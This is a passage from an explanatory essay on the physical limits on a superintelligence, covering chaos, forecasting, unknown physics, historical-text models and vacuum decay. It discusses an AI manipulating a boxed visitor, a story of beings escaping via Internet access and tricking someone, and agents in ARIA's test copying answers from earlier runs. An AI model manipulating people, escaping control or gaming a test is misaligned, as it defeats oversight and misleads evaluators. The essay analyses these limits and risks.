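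In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Heninger considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round posts, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, it hits the curved surface at a slightly different angle. Reflection doubles the difference in angle, and the actual and expected paths move apart as the ball crosses to the next post. By then the error in its position is at least 2 × 5/2 = 5 times as large.

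λ is therefore ln 5, or about 1.6, per bounce. If a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error reaches 2 centimetres, the radius of a post, after about three bounces. With a measurement a million times better, accurate to the width of an atom, it takes about twelve bounces. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond that.

Twelve bounces is too low to be a physical limit. Heninger appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which prevents anyone from measuring an object's position and velocity precisely at the same time. But the principle matters much less for heavy objects than for light ones. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, it would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than an atom. This would extend the forecast to about 22 bounces. Even atomic precision would be extraordinarily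 difficult to reach, because the ball and posts are made of moving atoms. The main argument still holds, since measuring the ball ten million times more precisely adds only about ten bounces.

### What AI has done for the weather forecast

Weather is the standard example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season. If errors doubled every two days, λ would be about 0.35 per day, and measurements a million times more precise would extend the forecast by about 40 days.

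The real atmosphere probably allows much less. An error about a single thundercloud can double within an hour or so and then spread to larger weather systems, so each improvement in measurement adds less forecasting time than the last. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could make the forecast horizon finite, however small the initial errors. In a common model of turbulence, each halving of the smallest feature the instruments can detect adds about 0.63 times as much forecasting time as the previous halving. Infinitely many halvings would then add only about 2.7 times as much time as the first (1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7). Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

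AI has improved forecasts within that limit. Google DeepMind reported in December 2024 that its GenCast model beat the leading conventional system at forecasts up to 15 days ahead. GenCast generates many possible forecasts and estimates how likely each kind of weather is, so it can be useful even when a single best guess is no longer reliable.

In June 2025 the company released an experimental model for hurricanes and other tropical cyclones, and the US National Hurricane Center began working with the company to evaluate the forecasts. If errors in a storm's predicted path double every two days, the formula for the horizon implies that a model that made those errors 30 per cent smaller would extend the horizon by about one day.

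An extra day would be very valuable to a city that has to evacuate. GenCast's results also suggest that conventional forecasting had not found all the useful patterns in the available observations. The post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that chaos would limit a superintelligence to roughly human abilities only if people had already found nearly all the regularity in the world. Chaos theory gives no reason to believe that they have. The post adds that a careless version of the argument from chaos would prove that people can't make plans either.

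### Steering without a long forecast

An agent often doesn't need to know exactly what will happen. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. They add that the statistics of more complicated systems can change unpredictably.

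Most critics of the pinball example accept its mathematics but deny that it limits players' skill. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger argues that people who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But the essay also describes how professional players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for ramps that return it. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page says that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired.

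Frequent correction can also control a chaotic system. If Heninger's table had a magnet underneath, along with the camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the magnet could nudge the ball back to its intended path after each bounce. The error would grow from a tenth of a millimetre to half a millimetre before the next correction, then shrink again. The ball could stay on its path indefinitely, even though the same camera is only precise enough to forecast about three bounces. The LessWrong commenter cites fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold a turbulent plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

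Chaos can even reduce the force needed to steer a system, since a small push at the right moment can have a large effect. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligence is not omniscience* claims that an agent with any influence over a chaotic system could largely control it for as long as it liked, given precise enough measurements and a good enough model. Others reply that opponents who can react faster may cancel the agent's pushes, and that the agent has to keep intervening. If it loses contact with the system, it soon loses control.

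*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the example of a story in which an AI in a sealed box makes one remark to a visitor. The remark slightly changes the visitor's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a long chain of events that the AI planned and no person could follow. To plan this, the AI would have to forecast many people's exact behaviour, and probably the weather too. Chaos makes such a plan extremely implausible, however intelligent the AI is.

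An AI that talks to a person every day can watch how they respond and adjust. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate, though they say it is unsettled how much chaos in single neurons affects behaviour. Their critics answer that people already manipulate each other without predicting anyone's exact thoughts. If chaos protects people, it would do so best when they can get away from the AI. One commenter suggests that a retreat into nature might be enough to clear an AI's influence from someone's mind. Cutting off an AI's access to information and ways of acting may therefore be useful even if nobody can match its intelligence.

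An agent can also choose a plan that doesn't depend on the chaotic part. Someone who wants a high pinball score could open the machine and change the display, and someone who wants to stay dry in Paris next July can bring an umbrella.

### How much room there is above people

Headroom is the gap between human performance at a task and the best performance that the laws allow. Heninger and Johnson write that it might be small because people already do the task almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because the task is so hard that nobody can do it well, as with predicting the twenty-fifth bounce of a pinball. A contest can also be too unequal for intelligence to help. Even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones.

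These limits do not show that an AI would have little room to improve on human performance in tasks such as designing machines, writing software or proving theorems. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objects that the essay conflates whether a superintelligence would know everything with whether it could be far more capable than people. The commenter imagines an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually able people, each thinking a hundred times faster than a human. Such an AI would be far more capable than humanity without being omniscient.

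The limits on computing allow such a system. If one person's thinking takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the whole workforce would need 10³⁰. Chips from early 2025 would use about 10¹⁷ watts to do this, more than half the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. At Landauer's bound, with ten erasures per operation, it would take about 29 gigawatts, less than 1 per cent of the world's current electricity generation. The estimate for one brain could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and the workforce would still be possible. However, its members would have to wait as long as anyone else for slow experimental steps, such as growing a cell culture.

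## Could an AI use physics we do not yet know?

The limits on computing and forecasting come from known physics, which may be wrong. An AI with a better theory could do things that today's theories forbid without breaking any actual law. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*, an article on the AI risk website AISafety.info, argues that the laws of physics are the only hard limit on a superintelligence, but that people may have misidentified them. Newton's theory of gravity was also well supported until observers found conditions where it failed. If faster-than-light communication turned out to be possible, for example, an AI could affect places that relativity puts out of its reach.

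Yudkowsky has used the example of sending the design of an air conditioner to the distant past. Medieval craftsmen who managed to build one from the instructions would still be surprised when cold air came out. The machine squeezes a vapour until it is hot, then lets it condense outdoors, where it gives off heat. The liquid then evaporates indoors, where it takes up heat from the room. Vapours behaved this way in the Middle Ages too, but nobody knew it, so a craftsman could have studied the design without seeing what it was for. An AI's plan might baffle people today in the same way.

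The designers of the air conditioner, though, could draw on more than two centuries of experiments with gases and heat. How much an AI could gain from unknown physics depends on how much useful physics remains to be found and how quickly the AI could find it.

### What relativity changed

In Newton's mechanics, a mass m moving at speed v has an energy of motion of ½mv². Special relativity changes this to

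½mv² × (1 + ¾v²/c² + …),

where the remaining terms are smaller still at ordinary speeds. By Newton's formula, a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 30 metres a second has 675,000 joules. At that speed v²/c² is about 10⁻¹⁴, so relativity adds about five billionths of a joule, enough to lift a mosquito by a fifth of a millimetre. The correction reaches 1 per cent only at about 34,000 kilometres a second, and nobody had studied matter moving that fast before the experiments on electron beams in the 1890s.

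Every new theory has to agree with old data in this way. People had already measured how cannonballs and planets move, so a theory that predicted noticeably different motion for them would have been false. A successor to relativity might allow strange things near a black hole, but it can't make a car weightless on an ordinary road, because we already observe that cars there have weight.

Relativity also helped to explain an enormous new source of power. By E = mc², anything that releases energy loses mass. Burning a kilogram of good coal releases about 30 million joules, so the coal and oxygen together lose about a third of a microgram. That is too little for a chemist's scales to detect, so the old rule that burning conserves mass still works in practice. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 80 trillion joules, about 2.7 million times as much as the coal, and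 the uranium loses about 0.9 grams.

Nobody could have got from E = mc² to a reactor by thought alone, because the equation gives the energy released when a gram of mass is lost but doesn't identify the materials that can lose it. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Five years later the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, expecting to make similar or heavier elements, and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. The first reactor ran in December 1942.

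A threat model based on the leading expert's view in 1933 would therefore have missed nuclear weapons, which arrived twelve years later. It would still have correctly ruled out perpetual motion, because fission releases energy that uranium has stored since before the Earth formed, and a reactor stops when its fuel runs out.

### Is everyday physics finished?

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that the laws underlying everyday life are now completely known. He made the case in blog posts in 2010 and more formally in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). "Everyday life" includes people, computers and chemistry, but not dark matter, the inside of a black hole or the first moments after the Big Bang. The laws are those of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their forces, together with general relativity where gravity is weak.

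According to quantum field theory, the framework behind the Standard Model, if an undiscovered particle could push on the atoms in someone's body, then colliding ordinary matter with enough energy could create that particle. Physicists have recorded the results of particle collisions for decades, so any particle they have missed must be very heavy, be very short-lived, or interact too weakly to make a difference to atoms. A heavy particle can carry a force only over a tiny distance. If it were about a thousand times as heavy as a proton, the force would reach about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. A new force with a longer range would have to be weaker than gravity, which is already negligible between everyday objects, or delicate laboratory balances would have detected it.

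In 1900, physicists had no theory of the atom, and a small laboratory experiment could show that they were missing something. Radium stayed warmer than its surroundings with no visible fuel, which hinted at nuclear energy decades before the discovery of fission. No benchtop experiment today shows an agreed anomaly of that kind.

Some critics object that Carroll's argument assumes quantum field theory, which could be wrong. Carroll can answer that a replacement would have to reproduce the old theory's successes in everyday conditions, just as relativity reproduces those of Newtonian physics. If he is right, Goertzel's worry that new physics could invalidate a safety proof applies mainly to machines that work in extreme conditions.

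An AI could also create such conditions itself, as the builders of the first reactor did, and this is a more serious difficulty for a threat model. Some proposed theories predict magnetic monopoles, isolated north or south poles that would be far too heavy for any existing collider to make. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that such a monopole could make one proton after another decay and survive each time. That could release about a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as fission. Carroll's argument doesn't exclude this, because a few monopoles might be left over from the early universe. But nobody has found one, and an AI would have to find one before it could use this process.

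Physicists can also know the laws without knowing everything they allow. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered a ceramic that loses its electrical resistance at a higher temperature than any earlier superconductor. Physicists still do not agree on why such materials superconduct, but few think the explanation would need a new fundamental law. An AI's equivalent of the air conditioner may well rely on an effect like this, which would be as surprising as new physics but compatible with Carroll's claim.

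The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that a superintelligence very likely won't overturn the known laws of physics and that its inventions may look familiar. It cites AlphaZero, a chess program that learned without human games and still rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. A commenter replies that the result depends on how rich the game is, and that Go programs have departed further from human play. Chess and Go programs start with the complete rules, so their results are weak evidence about whether an AI could find rules that nobody knows.

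### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see stars flicker in a code, at about one bit a second. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a kind of picture. Two more pictures arrive, ten years apart, the first of them ten years after the original. By the third, they have worked out much of the physics of the world in the pictures, which has five dimensions of space. To avoid theories that merely fit accidents in the data, they show bright students only the first 32 of a picture's 256 rows and test the students' theories on the rest.

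Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used observations very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps ranking it below Newton's theory. He accepts that there is a limit to this efficiency, because one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks the limit is far above anything people have achieved.

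A simple count of bits seems to support him. One frame from a cheap webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits for each, holds about 7.4 million bits. A commenter in a later debate guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. The trouble is that most of the bits in the frame have no bearing on which law is true. For two theories A and B and some data D, Bayes' rule gives

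P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If both theories predict the same pixels, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the data do not change the odds. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes the predicted acceleration of an apple by less than one part in a billion. An apple dropped at the first of three frames falls about two centimetres by the last, so the predicted positions differ by less than the width of an atom, which is too small for any webcam to detect.

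The ranking therefore depends on how plausible each theory was beforehand. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff's rule, as AIXI does. Under this rule, every extra bit in the shortest program for a theory halves the theory's initial probability. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 rebuttal by a computational physicist, argues that much simpler theories would rank first. For three frames, "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate" is enough. Newton's theory also needs the Earth, an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture.

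The physicist adds that a video of two apples would seem to contradict Newton, since they fall side by side and not towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but in ten seconds the attraction would move each by only about a billionth of a metre. (The rebuttal's own figure is about ten times smaller.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

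Commenters on the rebuttal disagree about which theory is simpler. One points out that Einstein's equations are short for anyone who finds curved geometry as natural as flat geometry, so a superintelligence might not rank them below Newton's. Another replies that the laws are only a small part of what the AI has to guess. It also needs the rules that connect the laws to the pixels, including that there is a camera on a planet with apples. An AI that preferred the shortest complete explanation might choose a false law because it made those rules shorter.

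The physicist also objects that the apple would fall in the same way inside an accelerating spaceship. This is correct, but Einstein started from the same fact. He took the inability of anyone in a closed room to tell gravity from acceleration as a clue that gravity is geometric. A superintelligence might notice the same clue and include general relativity among its hypotheses. But Einstein already had special relativity, which grew out of decades of experiments on light and electromagnetism.

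Yudkowsky's claim may be true as he worded it, since it requires only that the theory be on the list. An engineer needs to know which theory on the list is right, because a machine designed around one of a vast number of untested theories will almost certainly fail. The humans in *That Alien Message* also need more than pure thought to escape. They talk the aliens into giving them Internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, and trick someone into mixing vials that arrive by post.

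### Models trained on the past

Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern AI model could do if it had trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They suspect an obstacle they call the abstraction barrier, which is that a model trained on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones.

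No person alive in 1650 could have reached general relativity either. It took more than two centuries after Newton, during which people built better telescopes and discovered how electricity and magnetism are related. The model in the thought experiment has none of their instruments, so its likely failure could be due to a lack of data as much as a lack of imagination.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are built in a way that rules out abduction, which means inventing an explanation that would make sense of the facts. Einstein needed abduction to find his axioms. He had too few observations for induction, which finds a general rule in many examples, and he could not use deduction, which draws conclusions from a rule, because axioms are where deduction starts. In Zahavy's view, language models could plausibly do the deductions once they had Einstein's assumptions.

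In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for scientific breakthroughs in general.

Several groups have trained models on historical text. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes Michael Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, which used a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and roughly 22 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from before 1900. Hla trained the model on general text, then on physics texts, then to follow instructions, and finally with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. He described experiments to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks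 electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which illustrates the link between gravity and acceleration.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes the results. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It didn't develop the idea, and it mostly failed, often producing sentences that sounded like the physics of the time but didn't connect the facts. These failures are weak evidence about stronger systems, because the model was tiny by current standards. Its one good answer is also weak evidence of creativity, because Hla had chosen the experiments that mattered.

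Making the model much larger is difficult because the surviving text from before 1900 is limited, and later text tends to slip in. Hla's standard model was trained on some later text, so *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a stricter version. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model, has a cutoff at the end of 1930, but Zhang reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Misdated documents are one cause of such leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to check for them by testing whether a model can recall events from after its cutoff, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a historical model did produce general relativity, its makers would first have to show that the theory wasn't in its training text.

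### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can avoid this kind of leak by inventing the world as well. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. According to Zhang, it produced a different law for each planetary system, all of them wrong. A model can predict the next point on an orbit from patterns in earlier orbits without relying on a single law. Launching a rocket requires the law, because a rocket with its engine on doesn't follow any of the orbits in the data.

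Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, worry that AI for physics is moving toward prediction without theory. Early programs searched for explicit equations, while many of the most successful recent ones predict the weather or the shapes of proteins without any. Shalyt and colleagues compare these recent programs to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of bronze gears that predicted eclipses without a theory of gravity. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. They list AI examples of new solutions and new equations, but none of a new framework.

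An AI might exploit a physical effect it couldn't explain, just as farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But without a theory, its predictions would be reliable only near the conditions it has data about, and physicists expect undiscovered laws to show up mainly outside those conditions.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes five virtual worlds where AI models can run experiments as well as study data. The worlds cover physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and causal relationships. Each has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. For up to 24 hours, the AI repeatedly explores, proposes several hypotheses, picks one and runs an experiment to test it. It then submits its theory, and other models count how many of the rules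 it found.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Causal relationships | All but 1 | All |
| Physics, genetics and ecology | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

The last three worlds contained rules that no model found. The scoring is also generous, because ARIA counts the best of three attempts and doesn't penalise false rules. Even so, scores rose sharply over the six months before the test, and newer models may well do better. The results count against the view that language models can only repeat laws they have read about. In early runs, some agents looked for the answers in records of previous attempts, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another.

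In at least one respect, a hidden rule in a virtual world is easier to find than a new law of nature. The designers made sure that the rules could be found with the instruments available there, but the instrument needed to find the next law of nature may not exist yet.

AI models' knowledge of existing physics is probably not the main problem. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists led by a team at Yale reviewed 250 AI answers marked wrong in physics tests and found real physics mistakes in only 12. After the reviewers corrected the faulty questions, scores rose from as low as 30 per cent to as much as 94 per cent.

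There are also signs that AI can form new concepts. In May 2026 an AI refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Mullainathan told *Nature* that this was a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions, although it also relied on ideas already in the literature. Mathematicians can check such a proof as soon as it is finished, but testing a new theory of physics requires an experiment.

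### Why thought can't outrun experiments

An AI may propose new laws as fast as it can compute, but Genewein and colleagues point out that it can confirm them only as fast as physical processes allow. Simulations cannot replace experiments when the law is in doubt, because a simulation follows whatever laws its programmers put into it. However powerful the computer, a simulation of Mercury based on Newton's laws will produce the orbit those laws predict, which differs slightly from the real one.

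Faster thinking therefore brings diminishing returns. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates that AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person on current hardware. Suppose a project needs eight years of human thinking and two years of experiments, one after the other. At that speed, the AI would finish the thinking in about seven hours, but the experiments would still take two years, so the whole project would be only about five times faster. Thinking a million times faster would save less than another seven hours.

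An AI could also shorten the two years. It might design better experiments, run many of them at once, or notice that the answer is already in old data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. The excess is about 43 arcseconds, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, per century. Einstein explained it in 1915 without any new observations. A superintelligence that read every scientific paper and reanalysed every public dataset might find clues that people have overlooked.

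Einstein's work on starlight shows that reasoning can improve a physical prediction but cannot confirm it. In 1911 he calculated how much the Sun's gravity should bend light from distant stars, and got about half the correct angle. By 1915 he had corrected the figure by reasoning alone, but nobody could be sure which figure was right until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse. The First World War ruined an attempt in 1914, and confirmation came from an eclipse in 1919, which would have happened no sooner if Einstein had thought 10,000 times faster.

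A counting argument also limits the AI, as it did the card sorter. Telling a million equally likely theories apart requires about 20 experiments with two possible outcomes each. If the AI can plan all 20 in advance, it can run them side by side and wait only for the slowest. Often it can't, because it needs one result before it knows what instrument to build next. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* expects this for fusion power, where an AI would run imperfect simulations of known methods for confining the fuel, then work out which experiments would improve its designs.

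Whether people would notice an AI's experiments also depends on the size of the instruments. The Large Hadron Collider, which tests physics at the highest energies reached in a laboratory, occupies a tunnel 27 kilometres long and took 14 years from approval to its first beam. People would probably notice an AI building a bigger one. They might not notice an experiment like the one in which Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission. A museum in Munich displays their apparatus on a single table.

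## Could the constants of nature be altered?

The electron's mass is usually listed as a constant of nature, but in the Standard Model it is a fixed number multiplied by the strength of the Higgs field, which fills all of space. If something changed the field's strength, electrons and quarks would have different masses, though the equations would stay the same. Physicists call one such change vacuum decay, and it is the closest that known physics comes to a way of altering the laws. A more speculative possibility is that the world is a computer simulation, whose rules someone could edit or exploit.

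### A ball in a shallow dip

Cosmos' *Vacuum decay* compares the Higgs field to a ball on a track, where height represents energy. A ball at the bottom of the lowest valley can fall no further, and physicists call this state a true vacuum. But the ball might be resting in a shallow dip partway up a hillside, in a false (or metastable) vacuum that lasts only until something gets the ball past the rim.

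An ordinary ball needs a push, but a quantum field can occasionally get past the rim without one, by tunnelling. Coleman and De Luccia (1980), in *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay*, describe what happens next. A tiny bubble of true vacuum appears. Its wall costs energy in proportion to its area, while its interior releases energy in proportion to its volume. If the wall costs σ per unit of area and the interior releases ε per unit of volume, a bubble of radius R has energy

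E = 4πσR² − (4π/3)εR³.

Suppose σ and ε are both 1. The bubble's energy is about 8.4 at a radius of 1, peaks at 16.8 at a radius of 2, and falls to zero at a radius of 3. A bubble with a radius below 2 shrinks, and a larger one grows. Spontaneous decay tunnels past the peak and produces a bubble of radius 3, which has zero energy, so energy is conserved. Triggering decay without waiting for tunnelling would require concentrating 16.8 units of energy in a bubble of radius 2.

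The wall of a growing bubble soon moves at almost the speed of light, so nobody in its path would see it coming. Coleman and De Luccia write that in a new vacuum "there are new constants of nature" and that chemistry as we know it is impossible. Physicists measure the Higgs field in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), the unit they also use for energy and mass. A proton's mass is about 1 GeV. The field's present strength is 246 GeV, and the rim of the dip, if there is one, is probably near 10¹⁰ GeV. At that strength an electron would be roughly 20,000 times as heavy as a proton is now.

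The deeper law gives the energy of the field at every strength, so the decay would not change it. An agent that triggered the decay could not choose the new constants, because this law determines the strengths at which the field can settle. The agent could not use the new constants either. In the case that Coleman and De Luccia studied, the inside of the bubble collapses under gravity within microseconds.

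### How long the vacuum should last

Nobody knows whether the Higgs field has a deeper valley. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 14,000 GeV, and physicists have to extrapolate the Standard Model to energies about a million times higher. At very high field strengths h, the energy density is approximately λh⁴/4, where λ changes slowly with h. The field has a deeper valley if λ becomes negative.

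Whether the present vacuum is completely stable depends mainly on the strength of the strong nuclear force and the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Hiller, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) uses an average top mass of 172.4 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.7. The vacuum would be completely stable if the true mass were 171.1 GeV, which is 1.9 standard deviations lower. Another way of determining the mass gives 172.57 GeV with an uncertainty of only 0.29, which puts stability about five standard deviations away. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) finds that the answer still depends on how physicists determine the mass, and *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) concludes that the data cannot yet exclude stability. All these results assume that no undiscovered particle affects the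 Higgs field at high energies, and such a particle could reverse the conclusion.

If the vacuum is metastable, it should still last far longer than the universe's current age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) gives a lifetime of 10¹⁶¹ years, with 95 per cent confidence that it exceeds 10⁶⁵ years. *Higgs criticality in and beyond the Standard Model* (Steingasser, 2024) gives 10⁹⁸³ years, with an uncertainty range of 10⁵⁵³ to 10²³⁹³ years.

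The estimates vary so much because the decay rate contains the factor e^(−8π²/(3|λ|)), which is about 10⁻¹¹⁴³ when λ is −0.01 and about 10⁻⁵⁷² when λ is −0.02. A small error in the top quark's mass can therefore change the estimated lifetime by hundreds of powers of ten. Even with the shortest of these lifetimes, spontaneous decay is too unlikely to matter for practical planning.

Physicists can't observe the decay of the real vacuum, but they can test the theory of bubbles on substitutes. In Trento, Italy, a team put a cloud of ultracold atoms into a metastable state and saw bubbles of a lower-energy state form. *Ultra-cold atoms as quantum simulators for relativistic phenomena* (2025) points out that quantum fluctuations did not cause these bubbles, so the experiment did not test the tunnelling that matters for the Higgs field. In *Bubbles in a box*, Jenkins, Peiris and Pontzen (2025) found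 that bubbles in such experiments tend to start at the container's edge, as they do in a glass of fizzy water, and hide the ones in the middle that resemble those in cosmology. The researchers propose a way to prevent this. Other groups have used different systems, including a quantum annealer (a type of quantum computer) with 5,564 qubits and, in *Probing False Vacuum Decay and Bubble Nucleation in a Rydberg Atom Array* (2025), a grid of highly excited atoms.

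These experiments are safe because the "vacuum" that decays is only a state of the atoms or qubits, and the bubble can't spread beyond them. The experiments may show whether the tunnelling formula is right, but not whether the Higgs field has a lower-energy state than its current one.

### What cosmic rays have already tried

A particle collider is unlikely to set off the decay early, according to an argument that Hut and Martin Rees published in 1983 and that Hut recounts in *Vacuum Stability*. Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can provide. Two of the most energetic ones occasionally collide, with a combined energy of up to 10¹¹ GeV, about seven million times what the Large Hadron Collider reaches. Many such collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us. If any of them had started a bubble, the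 bubble would probably have destroyed us already.

The argument works only if the natural collisions are similar enough to the artificial ones. The physicist Lev Okun, who worked on vacuum decay in the 1970s, recalls in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* that he reassured himself that every possible collision had already occurred in the early universe. A colleague objected that nobody had collided two lead nuclei. Hut extended the argument to heavy nuclei in 1984 and again found no reason to worry.

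Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that our survival alone doesn't show that such catastrophes are rare, because people could only find themselves in a region that had survived. To avoid this bias, they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If an average region were destroyed every billion years, only about one in 9,000 would last that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier than ours. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike at most about once in a billion years. An earlier safety review had suggested that potentially dangerous collisions happen in nature at least a thousand times as often as in accelerators, so they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹²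 a year.

The physicist Adrian Kent disputes both figures in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a young planet and an old one have the same chance of surviving the next billion years, and we cannot infer the rate from when the Earth formed. Kent is right about asteroids, but vacuum decay seems to be an exception because a region that has decayed can never form a planet. Kent's objection to the second figure is harder to answer. On cautious assumptions, the safety review showed only that natural equivalents of the experiments occur ten times as often, not a thousand. Kent also denies that a yearly risk of 10⁻¹² would be reassuring when the loss would include everyone alive and all future generations.

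Tegmark and Bostrom say their bound does not generally apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible. If a machine does something that never happens in nature, the survival of the universe so far is no evidence that the machine is safe.

### What a machine would have to do differently

*Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) shows that such a machine is at least conceivable. If the rim is at 10¹⁰ GeV, the smallest bubble that would grow contains about 500 joules, which an electric kettle uses in a quarter of a second. The difficulty is arranging that energy into about 1,000 or more Higgs particles, all overlapping in a space billions of times smaller than a proton.

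Two colliding particles could carry that much energy, but they would almost never turn into this arrangement. Strumia finds that the probability is suppressed by a factor of roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, comparable to spontaneous decay. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, nature has produced fewer than e¹⁶⁰ collisions with enough energy, or about 10⁶⁹, so cosmic rays would not have triggered decay even if the vacuum is metastable. Collisions of a thousand cosmic rays at once could have triggered it, but Strumia calculates that none has ever happened at these energies.

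Cosmic rays are good evidence that ordinary colliders are safe, because those colliders also smash particles together a few at a time, with much less energy. But we can't learn from them whether a thousand Higgs particles, brought together on purpose, would destroy the universe, because we would observe the same harmless cosmic rays either way.

Strumia argues that the hot early universe does not fill the gap. Although it contained enormous numbers of closely packed energetic particles, its heat would also have raised the rim of the dip, so decay would have remained extremely slow. A machine would have to assemble the Higgs particles without heating their surroundings much.

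Strumia describes two ways to try, and calls them futuristic and unrealistic. One is to aim four or more beams of electrons at a single point, with all the electrons spinning in the same direction relative to their motion. In a computer simulation, the beams built up the Higgs field until a bubble formed and grew, but beams 10 per cent weaker failed. Simplifications in the calculation could introduce errors of more than 10 per cent, so it doesn't establish that the method would work.

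The successful beams delivered about as much energy as a small electric car's battery holds. But each electron needed an energy of about 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV. To hold protons of that energy, a ring with the Large Hadron Collider's magnets would have to be about 190 million kilometres around, a fifth of the length of the Earth's orbit. Electrons would be even harder to hold, since they lose energy much faster on a curved path.

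The other method would use well over a thousand colliders, each making Higgs particles that fly towards a common centre. Even at 10⁹ GeV, a Higgs particle travels less than half a micrometre on average before it decays, so every collider would have to make its particles within that distance of the centre.

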